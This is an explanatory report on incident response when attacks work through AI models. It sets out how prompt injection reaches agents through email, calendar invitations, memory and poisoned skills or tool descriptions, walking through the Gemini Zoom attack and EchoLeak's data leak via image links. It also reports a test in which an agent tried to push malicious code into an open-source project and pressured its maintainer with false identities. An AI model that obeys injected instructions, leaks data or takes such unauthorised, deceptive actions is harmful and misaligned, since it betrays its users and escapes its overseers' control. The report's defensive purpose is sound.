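# Monitoring, red-teaming and incident response when an attack works through an AI model

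## Three ways a language model can be part of an attack

Incident response is the work of preparing for attacks on computer systems, detecting them, stopping them and restoring the systems. It developed around malicious programs, which are files that a defender can find, scan, analyze and delete. Language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, have added attacks in which the harmful part may be a paragraph in an email that a model reads, or the model's own behavior, rather than a program that a defender can scan and remove.

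In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the US government's guidance on incident response, gathered more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to work out how AI changes that guidance. In its report on the meeting, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warned that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" for SI ("super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI). How much of the response cycle breaks depends on the model's part in the attack. A model can supply a malicious program with code or commands, carry out instructions that an attacker has slipped into its input, or cause the harm through its own conduct, with no intruder on the network.

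### What a model reads and what an agent does

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragment of a word (a "token") is likely to come next and appending one. Its context window is all the text it has available when it produces an answer. In a business application, the window usually holds the developer's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation and any documents the application has fetched. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, whereas a person would see different things from people with different levels of authority.

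Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it does what the attacker wants. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in content that the model fetches. He explains that the model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark off outside text or train models to give the developer's instructions priority. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates a boundary that the model enforces.

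A model alone only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can trigger actions such as sending mail or running code. The application first puts a description of each available tool into the context window. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in a set format with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and puts the result back into the window as text, and the model continues from there. Tool calls matter to defenders because they are the point where text leads to action, and ordinary software can log, check or block them. However, any tool that fetches outside content can also bring an attacker's text into the window.

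Many agents get their tools from a separate service called a tool server, also known as an "MCP server" after the shared standard it uses, the Model Context Protocol. An agent may also load a skill, which is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task, such as preparing expense claims. A skill is mostly prose, but it has much of the effect of a program.

This report uses an invented example from here on. A firm gives its staff an AI agent that can read the firm's mail and documents and send mail. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's messages. The agent calls its mail tool, the messages enter the context window alongside the employee's request, and the model writes a summary. Nothing has gone wrong, but any stranger who knows a staff address can get text to a model that can send mail in the employee's name.

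### How security teams work now

Conventional defence starts at the endpoints, the laptops and servers where programs run. A signature identifies something known to be bad, such as by the hash of a malicious file or a distinctive sequence of bytes, and it catches what somebody has seen before. Behavioural detection looks at what programs do, such as a word processor opening a command shell or a process encrypting thousands of files in a minute. Endpoints, network equipment and login systems send telemetry (records of their own activity) to a central log search, often called a SIEM, where rules link events and raise alerts. Analysts in a security operations centre then assess the alerts and respond, typically by cutting a machine off from the network or disabling an account.

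These defences work unevenly even against conventional attackers. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two organisations that asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to test them by attacking their systems. At one, the testers broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges across the domain and moved on to further systems, and the security operations centre never flagged them. At the other, the centre caught and isolated the first intrusion, and the testers had to start again on the assumption that an attacker was already inside. AI-specific tools will not fix a team's inability to detect conventional intrusions.

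Around these tools sits a cycle of work. The current US version comes from Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, better known by its number, NIST SP 800-61r3. It has six functions, which for the firm with the assistant would look roughly like this:

- Govern: the firm sets its policy, including who may switch the assistant off.
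- Identify: it works out its present risks, which takes a list of the models, tools and accounts behind the assistant.
- Protect: it puts safeguards in place, such as a limit on the addresses the assistant can write to.
- Detect: it finds and analyses signs of a possible attack.
- Respond: it acts on the incident, beginning with containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading or doing more harm before anyone removes its cause.
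- Recover: it restores the systems and the work that depended on them.

The 2012 edition presented incident response as a closed loop carried out by a separate team. Most incidents then were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues treat the first three functions as everyday risk management that also supports incident response. For the same reason, they advise teams to share lessons as soon as they find them.

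The cycle carries over to AI fairly well, since none of its six functions requires the attack to be a file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, keeps all six and adds new tasks, such as inventorying prompts and datasets under Identify and switching to a safe snapshot of the model under Respond. The problems come from the assumptions responders make while carrying out these functions.

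### The three forms

Model-calling malware is ordinary malicious software that requests code or commands from a language model while it runs. For example, a program that an employee opened by mistake sends a model a description of the laptop, then runs the commands it gets back. The attack can work even if the victim doesn't use AI, and the model may belong to a reputable provider that is unaware of the attack. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) calls AI in this kind of role the attacker's "force-multiplier" and leaves open what the NIST guidance should tell defenders when only the attacker uses AI.

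Promptware is a prompt built to act as malware by using the permissions of the application that reads it. A stranger's email to an employee might instruct the firm's assistant to find messages about bank accounts and forward them to an outside address, which the assistant would do with the employee's access. This use of the term comes from *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which traces such attacks through seven stages. The paper leaves out conventional exploits of AI applications, such as memory corruption, because no prompt starts them. The damage depends on what the application is allowed to do. Promptware in a mail assistant can leak or send mail, while promptware in a programming agent with access to a command shell can run code on the machine.

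In the third form, the model's own behaviour causes the harm, either because the model is backdoored or because an agent takes an uninstructed action. A backdoored model has been trained or altered to behave maliciously when a hidden trigger appears. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a secret phrase that makes a model classify harmful content as safe. An uninstructed action is one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 in which an agent working on a cybersecurity exercise tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute counted 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs and found no resulting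 harm. The testers had allowed internet access and deliberately switched off some safeguards, so these figures don't show how often commercial products would fail.

Some sources classify backdoors and uninstructed actions separately. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes AI as the object of an attack from AI as the subject that causes harm, so a tampered model falls into the first category and a malfunctioning agent into the second. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies' guidance of October 2026 also separates the two, treating what a deliberately backdoored model does as instructed. The distinction matters for reporting. In both cases, though, responders at the start of an incident see a valid account doing something harmful, with no hostile text they can recognise in its input, and they don't yet know the cause.

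The forms can also combine. A prompt can lead an agent to download conventional malware, and malware on a laptop can plant text for an agent to read.

### Which assumptions fail

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) names three properties that response plans rely on and AI systems lack: deterministic behaviour, flaws that a patch can fix, and evidence in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. NIST's workshop also raised doubts about isolating a single host. These failures vary with the way the model is part of the attack.

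| Assumption | Model-calling malware | Promptware | Backdoored model | Uninstructed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The malicious logic sits in a file | In part | No | Yes, but unreadable | No |
| The same input gives the same result | In part | No | Not without the trigger | No |
| A patch can close the flaw | Usually, for the way in | No | No, but a clean model can replace it | Rarely |
| Isolating one host stops the attack | Usually, if caught early | Often not | Often not | Often not |

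Model-calling malware still has a file that a signature can catch, but the signature misses the part of the logic that arrives as text during the run, which may differ every time and may never be written to disk. Promptware consists only of text. Defenders can delete a hostile email once they know of it, but a filter for its wording will not stop the next one because, as David C warns, attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that when an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network traffic looks like an ordinary successful request. A backdoor sits in the file that stores the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). A hash can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but it cannot show whether the publisher's own copy contains a trigger.

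Repeatability matters most to investigators. An analyst can normally run a suspicious program in a sealed environment and watch it misbehave again. Brodt and colleagues list the outcomes of classical injection attacks as deterministic and those of promptware as non-deterministic. Meghnagi and colleagues advise reconstructing events from logs because the same malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next. If every run of a task carried the 8 per cent risk in the UK figures (10 in 122), and the runs were independent, a team that repeated the task ten times would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A clean re-run therefore doesn't rule out an attack, and one clean test after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the model has a backdoor, even a thousand clean tests may mean only that none of them contained the trigger.

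The assumption about patching is weakest for promptware. Promptware is usually compared to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers fixed that with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from interpreting the user's text as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models and thinks there may never be one. He prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. On this view, the sensible response is to limit those privileges, so that an assistant reading a stranger's mail has no more than the stranger does. Other remedies include stricter instructions, filters and a newer model version, but each can change unrelated behaviour, so Meghnagi and colleagues want a full set of tests re-run after every fix. With model-calling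 malware, a patch can still close the hole through which the program came in.

Isolating the machine may not stop the agent, because the agent may be running elsewhere. If the firm's assistant runs in a provider's cloud, it keeps reading mail after the security team unplugs the employee's laptop. If the hostile message went to a shared mailbox, it is still there, and every colleague's assistant that opens it takes in the same instructions. Brodt and colleagues note that a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. Revoking the assistant's permissions would stop it, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop's participants asked for more attention to revoking credentials and to containment by authorisation. Model-calling malware is again the exception, because it runs on the laptop itself and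 needs a connection to its model, so taking the laptop off the network cuts it off from the model.

### What still holds

An attack that works through a model still leaves a good deal of ordinary evidence. An agent needs an account or an access token to do anything in another system, and that system can record the use. Malware that calls a model has to reach it over the network, unless it carries its own copy. Files that an agent changes on a server can be detected like any other changed files. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, points out that the record of a hosted agent's steps may lie with its vendor, but the logs of the identity provider, the cloud account and the data platforms stay with the affected company. The receiving systems write these logs, so an agent can alter them less easily than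 its own account of events.

SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* calls central log search, endpoint detection and identity records the foundation, and warns that a separate monitoring system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches". That is a reason to extend the existing tools. However, their standard rules fire on volume, speed and known attack patterns, and an agent can exceed its task without showing any of these. An agent may be permitted to use a tool for some tasks but not others, and the tool's log seldom records which task the agent was on. For example, a firm's mail server will show that its AI assistant sent a message to an outside address at 9.12 under a valid account, but not whether an employee asked for that, a stranger's email caused it, or the model did it with no instruction from anyone.

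## How a malicious prompt carries out an attack in stages

To find out why the firm's assistant sent that message at 9.12, an investigator has to trace it back to the text the model had read, then find anything else that text set off. The promptware kill chain is a way of organising this work. In security, a "kill chain" is the series of steps an attacker goes through to do damage. Lockheed Martin published a well-known version for computer intrusions in 2011, and defenders like the idea because breaking one step can stop the whole attack.

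Brodt and colleagues adapted it to prompts in January 2026. Their first version had five stages, and the February revision has seven: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective.

### Why the authors reject the comparison with SQL injection

David C objected to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because SQL injection has a dependable fix and prompt injection doesn't. Brodt and colleagues object that the comparison understates the damage prompt injection can do. SQL injection takes effect in a database and typically harms only what the database holds, while prompt injection takes effect in the application around the model, so the harm can extend as far as the application's permissions allow.

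They find prompt injection more like script injection, where an attacker gets a web page or application to run the attacker's own code, than SQL injection. Both compromise the application and can end in remote code execution (running the attacker's code on someone else's machine). A team thinking of SQL injection will look for a better input filter, whereas a team that expects several stages will also plan for what happens after the filter fails.

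### What happens at each stage

Suppose a stranger emails hidden instructions to an employee whose AI assistant reads the mail. Initial access begins when the attacker sends the email and ends when the application puts the email's text into the context window, which may be weeks later. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which proposes a rival six-stage lifecycle, separates the insertion of hostile content from its activation for this reason. An investigator who looks only at the day the harm occurred may miss the day the text arrived.

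Privilege escalation here means jailbreaking, or getting the model to do something that its training or the developer's instructions are meant to prevent. The attacker doesn't always need this step. An assistant that routinely forwards mail may forward a message for the attacker without being jailbroken.

Reconnaissance comes after access, whereas conventional attackers study a target before they break in. An attacker who plants a prompt on a public web page may not know which application will read it, so the prompt can instruct the model to find out which files, tools and storage it has and to choose the next step accordingly. The model can do this only once the prompt is in its context window. Attackers who already know the product can write the steps in advance and skip reconnaissance, though they may still research their victims beforehand. *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*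 (2026), a critique of the five-stage version by the security firm Kodem, counts the omission of such targeting as a gap.

A malicious prompt can persist in two ways. In the weaker form, it stays in an email, document or calendar entry and acts again whenever the application fetches it. In the stronger form, it gets into the application's long-term memory, which the application adds to every new conversation. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes tests with stored rules such as "invite a specified account whenever the user creates a calendar event". The request that triggers the rule is harmless, so reading what the user typed that day won't reveal the cause. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that a compromise can also last in document indexes, workspaces, access tokens and the channels that deliver updates, among other places, so deleting the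 original email may not be enough.

Command and control gives the attacker ongoing remote control. It requires persistence and an application that fetches content from the internet. In a demonstration in October 2024, a researcher planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it repeatedly check a GitHub page for new instructions. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, applications or people. In the Morris II demonstration of March 2024, a prompt in an email made an assistant copy the prompt into outgoing mail, where other assistants could read it. Actions on objective are the harm the attacker wanted to cause, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment.

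Brodt and colleagues match countermeasures to stages but don't list the evidence each stage leaves. Kodem had criticised the first version of the paper for the same omission. The traces in the table are inferences from how the stages work, and they exist only if someone kept the relevant records. The last column shows how many of the paper's 36 cases include each stage.

| Stage | What happens inside the application | Likely trace | Countermeasure | Cases |
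|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context window | The stored email or page; a record of the application fetching it | Filter inputs; fix the plan before reading outside text; process instructions and data separately | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it should refuse | Prompts and outputs that show a change of role or a dropped restriction | Safety training; marking off outside text; requiring several models to agree | 33 |
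| Reconnaissance | The model looks for tools, files and contacts | Lookups unrelated to the user's request | None in the paper; fewer tools and less data leave less to find | 1 |
| Persistence | Hostile text stays in a mailbox, index or memory | Memory entries with their time and source; repeated fetching of one item | Ask the user before saving memories; screen stored documents; reset memory | 17 |
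| Command and control | The application fetches new instructions | Repeated requests to the same outside address | Remove the persistent text; restrict outside addresses; filter what comes back | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The model starts another agent or application, or copies the prompt into outgoing content | A tool call the user didn't ask for; outgoing text that matches incoming text | Give each step only the tools it needs; isolate components; detect copied prompts | 11 |
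| Actions on objective | The application leaks data, spends money or runs code | Logs of the mail server, bank or other receiving system | Check actions against the task; ask for confirmation; run actions in isolation; plant canary tokens | 36 |

An application can fix its plan first by choosing which tools to call from the user's request alone, then keeping to that list after it reads outside text. If an employee asks for a summary, the plan contains no step for sending mail, and a hostile email cannot add one. The email can still distort the summary or change the contents of a call already on the list. A canary token is a unique marker in sensitive data that raises an alert when someone reads or transmits the data. The alert may come only after the data has leaked.

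Brodt and colleagues assessed these measures by reviewing the literature and ran no experiments of their own. They conclude that every measure strong enough to count as prevention makes the application noticeably less useful. Input filters inconvenience users little, but they only make an attack less likely to succeed (their error rates are covered later, with detection). They also found far more work on the two opening stages than on command and control or lateral movement, and none on reconnaissance.

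### The calendar invitation that opened Zoom

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through their own accounts. In these assistants, a central model called the orchestrator planned each job and called specialist agents for the calendar, home devices or the phone's applications. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent had its own separate context. These limits were sensible, but the orchestrator still received every agent's output, which could include an attacker's words.

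In the Zoom attack, the researchers sent an invitation with instructions in its title. They needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation, since some settings accept invitations only from known senders. Nothing happened until the user asked about upcoming meetings. The calendar agent then fetched the event and passed its title to the orchestrator, and this completed initial access. For privilege escalation, the instructions gave the model a new role, opening links, and told it to wait for an ordinary remark from the user, such as thanks. The next action therefore came in a later turn than the calendar lookup that had brought in the instructions.

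When the user made the remark, the orchestrator called the agent that controls the phone's applications and opened Zoom, which was the lateral movement. The phone then streamed video of the user to the attackers' meeting, which was their objective. Brodt and colleagues also count persistence, because the invitation stayed in the calendar and could take effect again whenever the assistant fetched it. The attackers didn't need reconnaissance because they knew the product, and they didn't set up a command channel.

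An investigator would have an invitation from an identifiable sender, a calendar lookup and a video call that the user hadn't requested. Only the call looks odd by itself, and the investigator can explain it only if the records show all three events in order.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google says that before publication it added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers for injected prompts. A confirmation before Zoom opens can stop the attack even when the invitation has reached the model, if the user reads the confirmation. The researchers had rated 10 of their 14 attack scenarios as high risk or worse. They estimated that none would exceed medium risk with all their recommended safeguards in place. They based this estimate on their judgement of how much skill and equipment an attacker would then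 need, and did not test whether a determined attacker could get past the safeguards.

### EchoLeak, a shorter chain

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details came out in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts without reproducing it.

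An outsider sent an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence. It contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if for the human recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. It then followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, and the request sent the details outside the organization.

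Two more safeguards should have prevented this. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in one format. A browser policy blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that would forward them to the attacker. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Unlike an earlier Copilot flaw, EchoLeak did not require the user to click anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw, which also began with an email and ended with inbox data leaving through a link, although the user had to click the link. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take concrete data from a production AI system is therefore too broad. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak against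 customers. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Brodt and colleagues count four stages for EchoLeak and five for the calendar attack. EchoLeak involved no lateral movement, because Copilot could already read the documents and produce an answer that triggered an outgoing request. An application with broad access leaves the attacker less to do. EchoLeak could still expose a company's internal files despite having fewer stages, so the number of stages is a poor guide to severity.

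The best stage at which to stop an attack also differs. EchoLeak never opened another application, so requiring confirmation before app launches would not have stopped it. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed by design if Copilot had never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. With that restriction, Copilot would sometimes ignore a relevant message from a customer. Their argument is theoretical, as are their ratings of other defences.

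The trace is also easy to miss. The request went from the employee's software to a Microsoft address, so a network log would record it as normal traffic. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to Gmail, the request came from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that in that case, records from the user's browser and the company's own machines might contain no sign of the leak.

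### What the 36 cases can support

The kill chain paper gives three counts of cases with four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in its table. Fifteen is the number of such cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone. The table has thirteen cases with four stages and nine with five, and no case has more than five.

Even the count of 22 depends on loose definitions. An email that stays in the inbox counts as persistence, although the attacker did nothing extra to keep it there. Without this weaker form of persistence, five of the 22 cases would fall to three stages. The entries for privilege escalation are also loose. PIAtlas, a taxonomy of injection techniques from another survey, *SoK* (2026), leaves out several of them because they describe the target or the delivery channel. Without those entries, seven of the 22 cases would fall to three stages.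 With both restrictions, 13 cases remain, and EchoLeak isn't one of them.

Brodt and colleagues say that attacks have grown more elaborate. In their table, none of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since. They call the cases prominent but don't say how they chose them, so the rise may partly reflect what researchers found worth publishing. Still, attacks plausibly have more room to develop now, since a chatbot without memory or tools gives an attacker few ways to persist or move laterally.

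Thirty-four of the 36 cases are the work of researchers or security firms. The other two are the Guardian's test of ChatGPT's search tool and the Freysa case of November 2024, in which someone talked an AI agent into handing over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The table is good evidence that these attacks can work against widely used products, but it can't be used to estimate how often criminals use them. Nor does the rise from seven to 15 show that a firm's own chance of being attacked has risen.

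### Whether promptware is malware

Calling a hostile prompt "malware" encourages a security team to treat it as the start of a campaign, with copies to find and further steps to interrupt. Kodem criticizes the paper but agrees with this approach, because teams can then reuse what they know about incident response, logging and where to place controls. In a Lawfare essay, Brodt and colleagues conclude that defenders should assume attackers will gain initial access and concentrate on limiting what follows.

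The word can also mislead. Kodem points out that promptware has no executable file, often persists only if the application retrieves it, spreads through workflows and does its damage through permissions. Kodem prefers to call these attacks exploits of agentic applications. Its point about spreading is slightly overstated, since the Morris II prompt did replicate itself, though it relied on the normal flow of email to do so.

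Kodem's description fits EchoLeak better. Deleting the email would have removed one attack, but Microsoft had to fix the underlying fault, which was how Copilot mixed outside mail with internal documents and displayed its answers. Responders need both to search for every copy of the hostile text, as they would with malware, and to correct the access that made the text dangerous, as they would with an exploit.

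Kodem also objects to calling jailbreaking privilege escalation. In security, the term normally means gaining rights that a system had withheld, such as moving from a user's account to an administrator's. A jailbreak changes what the model will do, but not the rights of the assistant's account. Kodem says the real boundary lies in tool permissions, isolation and human approval. It worries that teams who focus on jailbreaks will harden the model and leave excessive permissions in place.

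Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from traditional usage by defining privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities it already has. They also accept that some attacks need no jailbreak, and EchoLeak seems to be one of these. The kill chain paper's table lists Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved content for this stage of EchoLeak, and that is hardly a jailbreak. Copilot was doing its normal job of gathering documents and writing an answer, yet an outsider could obtain files he had no right to read. Reddy and Gujral also call that privilege escalation, in a sense much closer to the traditional one.

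The calendar attack raises a similar problem. The paper's table lists the delayed action as the privilege escalation, the appendix lists the new role, and elsewhere the paper discusses delayed actions under initial access. Kodem had asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident in the same way, and here the classification varies within a single paper.

Their general answer to such objections is that the kill chain is "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and that attackers may skip, merge or overlap stages. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly uses it as an optional view of operations, alongside a separate breakdown of the prompt's components. This supports using the stages as a checklist, since a responder can ask whether each one happened and what would show it. It does less to support the counts, because the claim that attacks grew from three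 stages to five depends on different people drawing the boundaries in the same place. An incident record should therefore give the action and the permission behind it, such as "the assistant sent the payroll file using the employee's access", and use the stage name only as a label.

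## Checking models, skills, tool servers and instruction files before use

The permission behind a harmful action often dates from the day someone connected a tool or installed a skill. Checks at that point can keep some hostile components out and limit what the others can reach. The main official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The document groups its recommendations by the stages of building and running an agent. For a firm that wants to check components before use, they fit into this order:

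1. List every agent, with its owner, model, tools and credentials.
2. Establish who publishes each component.
3. Scan its code and its text separately.
4. Pin the version that passed.
5. Watch for changes.
6. Give each agent its own short-lived credential.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads a firm's confidential mail and can write to outsiders arguably falls outside that advice, so a firm that uses one has more reason to do the checks properly.

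### Listing agents and their parts

For the example assistant, an entry in the list might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why a responder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager and a deputy | Someone must be able to switch it off |
| Model | Provider, exact version, and who runs it | The firm can inspect weights only if it holds them |
| Tools | Search mail, read documents, send mail; the server and version behind each | These set the limit on what hostile text can make it do |
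| Instructions | The developer's instructions and any skills or instruction files, with a hash of each | A later comparison will show whether they changed |
| Credentials | Its own account, what the account can reach, when access expires | Logs can then separate the assistant from the employee |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to compare this registry regularly with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Much of the benefit comes from denying access, because an unregistered agent then stops working and its user has to come forward.

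Ordinary inventory tools miss some components because agents install them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned tool servers. In 98 per cent of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its model's training data. Glow Labs, which did the research, looked only at sessions involving an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents choose one.

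Nobody noticed the installation because a trusted program was installing a public package, which endpoint detection treats as routine. The dependency scanner had no dependency file to read, and the software inventory registered no new application. In one session the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. A useful inventory therefore has to read the agents' settings files on each laptop. Many agent programs can also run a check before each action, which the firm can use to block servers that aren't on its list.

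The list should include what each server can do as well as what it is for. The security firm Reco examined 500 tool servers and found that half could run shell commands and roughly three-quarters could make outbound network calls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight*. If someone connects the mail assistant to a server that can run shell commands, for a minor convenience, a hostile email may be able to trigger commands on the machine.

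### Establishing who publishes a component

*Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) explains that attackers can register a tool server under a name one character away from a popular one, or claim a name that language models tend to invent. The security firm Aikido found 237 code repositories with skills that told agents to install a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. Aikido registered the name before an attacker could and then saw one to four downloads a day, which it attributes to agents following the skills. Checking a skill therefore has to include checking the packages named in its text.

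A listing in an official registry doesn't show that a tool server is safe. During an outbreak of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through software packages, OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* reported an entry in the official MCP registry that linked to a clean package and a malicious source repository, so a scan of the package alone would have missed the threat.

A firm cannot always find out who publishes a tool server. OX, which sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX could find a source owner for only 70 per cent of tool servers, compared with 93 per cent of packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. OX also found that 67 per cent of tool servers ran on infrastructure the publisher controls, where a customer cannot verify which code is running. A firm can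 refuse to use such a server or send it only what any outside company may see.

### Scanning code and text separately

A code scanner checks for known malicious files, calls that open a command shell, scripts that run during installation and dependencies with known flaws. It would miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary language. For example, a skill for preparing expense claims could tell the agent to copy each finished claim to an outside address. The skill contains no code, and when the agent follows the instruction, the only code that runs is the firm's own mail tool, which has already passed its scan. Searching the text for suspicious patterns wouldn't help, because an honest skill might use nearly the same words to send claims to the firm's accountants. The difference is who owns the address and whether the firm wanted the claims sent there.

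Tool servers need both checks, because the model also reads the descriptions of their tools. Security researchers call malicious instructions hidden in these descriptions "tool poisoning". In Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), Noma Security says that defenders can at least log calls to a tool server, whereas a skill's effect depends on the rest of the conversation and nobody can list its possible results in advance.

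A scanner that looked only for code that runs on installation or import would have missed every skill that OX flagged as suspicious in its study. None of those skills contained such code, but 26 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 44 per cent contained instructions to send data out. Among the tool servers that OX flagged, 22 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 per cent contained code that runs on installation or import.

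These percentages cover only components that OX had already flagged. They don't measure what share of all tool servers or skills is hostile, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give a count of flagged components that would let readers work it out. OX also has a commercial interest in concluding that older scanners are inadequate, but the expense-claim example suggests that they are inadequate for skills, whatever the exact numbers.

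Snyk, another security vendor, did calculate its rate from every skill it scanned, about 4,000, and found at least one critical problem in 13.4 per cent of them. Its critical category includes exposed passwords and keys as well as malware and prompt injection, so this isn't a rate of hostile skills either.

Scanners for text usually combine fixed rules with a language model acting as a judge. *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of malicious skills, uses fixed rules and several such judges to apply eight policies derived from a manual review of hundreds of skills. A rule can pick out an unfamiliar web address, while a judge can assess whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose. In a case reported by Google Cloud, security engines failed for several days to detect a project settings file that made a programmer's editor download and run code. Google's language-model analysis flagged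 the file from the behaviour the settings implied, and a human analyst confirmed that it was malicious. This is a single case chosen by the company that makes the tool, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

An AI model used to judge whether skills are safe can itself be attacked through the text it reads. Researchers at the AI Now Institute used prompt injection to make AI agents run an attacker's code while they were reviewing an untrusted codebase for security. The judge should therefore have no tools or credentials, and a person should read any skill that will handle sensitive data, even if the judge passes it.

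### Pinning versions and watching for changes

Pinning a component means fixing its exact version so that the version in use remains the one that passed the checks. It is easy to pin a component without pinning the packages it depends on. The network security firm Corelight configured a tool server to run one fixed release, but Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption. The launcher fixed the server's own version but ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded the dependencies again from a public package repository.

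Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file, starting it directly instead of through the launcher, and turning off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

The drawback of freezing code is that it goes out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for both up-to-date components and an approved list of tools and versions, but don't explain how to reconcile the two. A workable answer is to treat each update as a new component and repeat the checks before changing the pinned version. James Lagermann of Corelight checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates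 any affected server the next morning.

Pinning helps only if the approved version was safe. In OX's study, 82 per cent of the flagged components were malicious in the first version OX observed, though Infosecurity Magazine doesn't make clear whether the figure covers all of them or only tool servers. Pinning one of these would have preserved the malicious version, and an alert on changes would not have caught it because there was no clean version to compare it with.

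A customer cannot pin a tool server to a fixed version if it runs on the publisher's machines. The customer can save the tools' names and descriptions at approval, compare them at each start, and suspend the server if they differ. This will catch a rewritten description but not a change in the tool's code.

Approval has to apply to a component's contents, not just its name. Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* describes a 2025 flaw in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex ran the tool-server commands in a project's settings without user approval and never checked whether an entry had changed. An attacker could submit a harmless entry, wait for the project to accept it and then replace the command. OpenAI released a patch 13 days after Check Point reported the flaw.

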